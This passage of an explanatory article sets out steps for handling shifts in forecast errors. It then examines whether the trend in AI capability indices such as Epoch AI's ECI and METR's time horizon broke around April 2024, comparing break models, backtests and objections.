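1. **Check the data.** Look for errors, revisions and changed definitions in the outcome and in every input. Correct the old figures if possible.
2. **Check whether the period was hard.** Score a simple benchmark and a freshly fitted model on the same dates. If the errors have grown but still average about zero, widen the forecast intervals and leave the central forecast alone.
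3. **Leave out the largest error.** If the shift disappears, treat that observation as an outlier and wait for the next one.
4. **Look for a cause.** A known cause can reveal the date, how long the shift will last and whether the model lacks a variable. If adding the variable fixes the forecasts, no break is needed.
5. **Work out what the shift costs.** Do this at the horizons that matter for decisions. If correcting the forecast would change no decision, keep the model and go on monitoring.
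6. **Test the shift.** Allow for correlated errors and for every series, date and model that was part of the search. If missing a shift would be very costly, use a lower threshold for the temporary correction in the next step.
7. **Make a temporary correction.** If the shift is small or uncertain, average the old and new forecasts. If it is large and clear, add the average error since it began. The shop would add 20 units to next month's forecast.
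8. **Build a change-point model if there are enough data.** Six months can be enough for a large shift in the mean, but a new slope usually needs a longer period.
9. **Compare it with the simpler remedies.** Repeat the search for breaks at every past origin, and include stable periods. Then freeze the rules and run the model alongside the temporary correction on new data.
10. **Adopt the change-point model only if it has the lower loss.** Go on scoring the simpler method too, so that it is easy to switch back if the shift reverses.

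## Has the trend in AI capabilities changed, and does a break improve its forecasts?

Break tests are hard to apply to trends in AI capabilities because there are few observations and the measures keep changing. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines a model's scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one number. The *time horizon*, from the nonprofit evaluator METR, is the time a human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time.

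An index is useful because single benchmarks soon become too easy. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the ECI. They assume that model $m$ gets the following score on benchmark $b$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With $\alpha_b = 1$, a model one unit better scores 73%.

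Ho and colleagues estimated all these values together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The formula contains no dates, so it doesn't build in any trend. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

### A bend in April 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and keeps the 17 that set a new record. It fits a line with one bend to these 17, placing the bend at whichever of 5,000 dates gives the lowest squared error. That date is 8 April 2024, with fitted growth of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. A similar analysis of METR's time horizons found a 40% speed-up in October 2024.

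BIC is 47.0 with the bend and 50.4 without it, counting the bend's date as one ordinary parameter. Counting the date as two parameters, as Zhang and Siegmund's criterion does for jumps, would shrink the advantage from 3.4 to 0.6. BIC was lower with the bend in about 80% of 2,000 resampled datasets, but these datasets come from the same 17 records, so that percentage doesn't measure how often a steady trend would produce a false bend.

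Ho and colleagues did measure the false alarm rate of their own detection method, which signals an acceleration if the slope after the estimated break is at least a set multiple of the slope before it. When they simulated capabilities that grow steadily, the method gave false alarms in 38% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the amount of noise and the length of the data. On the real data they also found a break in April 2024, but the slope rose by a factor of 1.95, just under their threshold of 2.

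The slope before the bend depends on only six records. Four of them date from December 2021 to March 2022, when the record rose from 104 to 119 in 97 days. It then took almost two years to rise another 8 points. The figure of 8.3 points a year therefore averages a very fast stretch and a slow one. Epoch AI also warns that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain.

The date is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to 19 August 2024. The interval for the ratio of the slopes runs from 1.3 to 3.1. Epoch AI links the acceleration to *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. But OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, after the interval had ended. One possible explanation is that reasoning models brought a jump in level. A line with a bend can't jump, so it has to get steeper earlier to reach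 the new level.

### Eight shapes, scored on later dates

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight shapes by how well they predict later observations:

| Shape | Assumption about growth |
|---|---|
| Straight line | Constant |
| Two separate lines | Reasoning and non-reasoning models each have their own level and slope |
| Line with an optional bend | BIC determines whether the slope changed |
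| Log-augmented line | Speeds up, but less and less |
| Quadratic | The yearly gain rises by a constant amount |
| Power law | The gain rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | The gain rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | The measure becomes infinite at a finite date |

Epoch AI fitted these shapes to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a test of writing machine-learning code. It ran a rolling evaluation with an expanding window, starting in June 2024 for the ECI. The main score was the root mean squared error over the next six months, a period Epoch AI had chosen beforehand. It also left out small parts of the data, one at a time, to see whether the ranking of the shapes changed.

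For the first three measures, the two separate lines forecast best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast. But for any single measure, several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data don't show whether growth has been steady since the change or is still speeding up.

For WeirdML, a single straight line was best. Epoch AI suggests that this test is unusual because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in trend hard to detect.

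This is much better evidence than the original fit, but the winning shape benefits from hindsight, because nobody in June 2024 could have known that reasoning models would need a separate line. The report also doesn't explain how this shape makes forecasts from dates before reasoning models existed. The line with an optional bend is a fairer test of a break model, because its bend has to be estimated from the data in each training window.

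### 14 points a year against 6

In a later analysis, based on data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to 13 record-setting reasoning models and another to 10 record-setting non-reasoning models. The line for reasoning models rose 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. When the first reasoning models appeared, their line was already 4.7 points above the other, which is about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

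The slope of 6 depends heavily on GPT-4, the first of the ten models. It scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the next record, almost a year later, was only 0.3 points higher. Without GPT-4, the slope for non-reasoning models is about 11. GPT-4's score has a large effect on the comparison but is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1.

From February 2024 to February 2025, the best score among models without reasoning rose from 126.5 to 137.6. Progress was already fast among these models, so reasoning can't explain the whole acceleration. Epoch AI acknowledges that this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasoning, because developers also began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer at about the same time.

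### Did the break improve forecasts for 2026?

Four models set new records between January and June 2026, after the original analysis, so the published scores allow a simple out-of-time test. The table shows how well several methods would have predicted these records from the 17 earlier ones. The last column gives each method's forecast for 1 September 2026, when the record was 162.5.

| Method | Root mean squared error, four new records | Forecast for 1 September |
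|---|---|---|
| No change | 6.3 | 154.0 |
| One line through all 17 records | 5.0 | 159.4 |
| The same line plus its latest error | 2.1 | 162.5 |
| One line through the last two years' records | 1.1 | 167.1 |
| Line with the April 2024 bend | 0.9 | 166.5 |

On the four new records, the line with a bend was far more accurate than a single straight line through all the data. But a straight line through the last two years of records did almost as well without estimating a break. The difference of 0.2 means little, since revisions to individual scores are often larger.

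By 1 September, the forecast with a bend was 4.0 points too high, the single line was 3.1 points too low, and the corrected single line was almost exactly right. This comparison favours slower forecasts because the lines pass through scores on the days when models set records, and the record then doesn't change until the next one. Someone who wants to know the best available score on a given date would therefore reach a different conclusion from someone who wants to predict the next record.

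All of these forecasts start from the same origin, and the outcomes belong to one short path. The results support giving recent data more weight, but they don't show that an explicit break is better than a short training window.

### Six ways to forecast benchmark scores

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested forecasts of individual benchmarks instead of an index. Each forecast was based on either a model's release date or the amount of computation used to train it. Some methods predicted the benchmark score directly. Others first predicted a general measure of capability and then converted it into a score with an S-shaped curve. That measure was either PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, or Elo, a rating based on which of two answers users prefer.

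The 38 models were divided into four groups by release date. Each of the last three groups served as a test set, with all earlier groups as training data. The table gives the root mean squared error across six benchmarks, counting only models at the frontier. An error of 0.1 is ten percentage points.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from training computation | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
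| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |
| Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |

For their actual forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used the second-best method, which relies on release date and Elo, because Elo ratings were available for nearly all frontier models. The ranking of methods is uncertain, since each test group contained few frontier models and some test periods lasted only two months. The backtest therefore provides little evidence about forecasts a year ahead. It also doesn't include a no-change forecast.

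The forecasts for January 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, were 54% with a simple agent program and 87% with the best available one. GPT-5 had already reached 74.9% in August 2025, according to Zero Shot Press' *The November Revolution*. That is well above the lower forecast five months early, but a developer's published score is probably more comparable to the higher one. The higher forecast required the record to rise another 12 points by January, and a score from August can't show whether it did.

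None of the six methods allows for a break in the trend. Pimpale and colleagues fitted them almost entirely to models that came before reasoning models, and warned that reasoning could make progress faster than predicted. For RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, they expected models to match the human experts' baseline around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

### Objections to the measured acceleration

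Every new benchmark result can change the index's estimates for old models. In the December 2025 data, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. By September 2026 their order had reversed, with scores of 153.1 and 153.3. These revisions are small compared with a difference of 7 points a year, but they matter for short forecasts. A fair backtest would also need old versions of the index.

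A more serious objection is that the benchmarks changed along with the models. More than half of those Ho and colleagues list date from April 2024 or later, and many test coding, mathematics or long chains of steps. If new benchmarks mainly measure what new models are good at, the index can speed up even if general ability doesn't. The formula also assumes that the same type of curve links capability to scores on every benchmark. A different curve would change the distances between models and could bend a straight trend.

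METR's time horizon is only partly independent evidence. It comes from different data and is measured in human working time, which has a meaning outside the index. But its tasks also come mostly from software work, so the same bias could affect both measures. Epoch AI similarly notes that, in its 2026 results, the three measures that show an acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can easily train models. The acceleration in these fields would be real, but it might not extend to others.

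Using only record-setting models can also overstate the growth in capability if developers release more models each year. A model is more likely to set a record if its score happens to be overestimated, and the chance that some model gets such a score grows with the number tested. To check for this, Epoch AI repeated the 2026 comparison with the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. The main conclusions stayed the same.

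The faster growth may also be temporary. If growth returned to 8 points a year, a forecast that assumed 15 would be about 21 points too high after three years, which is more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* adds that real accelerations may be more continuous than a single break. A long-range forecast should therefore allow the slope to change again, in either direction.

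There is no clear sign of a slowdown so far. The record did not rise between 9 June and 1 September 2026, but it had also not risen for more than three months after o1 in December 2024. METR's time horizon reached roughly 17 hours in April 2026, according to the website Globaia, up from 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. However, METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable, and the interval for the 4.8-hour estimate ran from 1.8 to 20 hours. Globaia also reports that in November 2026, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, while cautioning that the public must rely heavily on METR's judgment.

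### Which tests has the break passed?

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Better fit after a penalty for extra parameters | Passed, by a small margin |
| Slope at least doubles, the threshold used by Ho and colleagues | Narrowly failed |
| Better forecasts than one line from several origins | Passed on three of four measures, with some hindsight |
| Better forecasts of new records in 2026 than one line | Passed, from a single origin |
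| Better forecasts than a short training window | About equal in 2026; no published comparison at earlier origins |
| Searched-date test with critical values for 17 records | No published result |
| Same test with the index as it stood at each origin | No published result |
| Same test with a fixed set of benchmarks | No published result |

The last test is difficult, and would take much more work than the others, because few benchmarks are both easy enough to separate the models of 2022 and hard enough to separate those of 2026.

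Epoch AI's September analysis also contains forecasts that new data can test. The predicted score for a model that sets a record on 3 December 2026 is 168.8, with a 90% interval from 165.2 to 175.0. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on the index in mid-November. But Epoch AI switched the index to a Bayesian model on 4 November, so a fair test requires either scoring the new models with the old method or refitting the September trend to scores from the new method.
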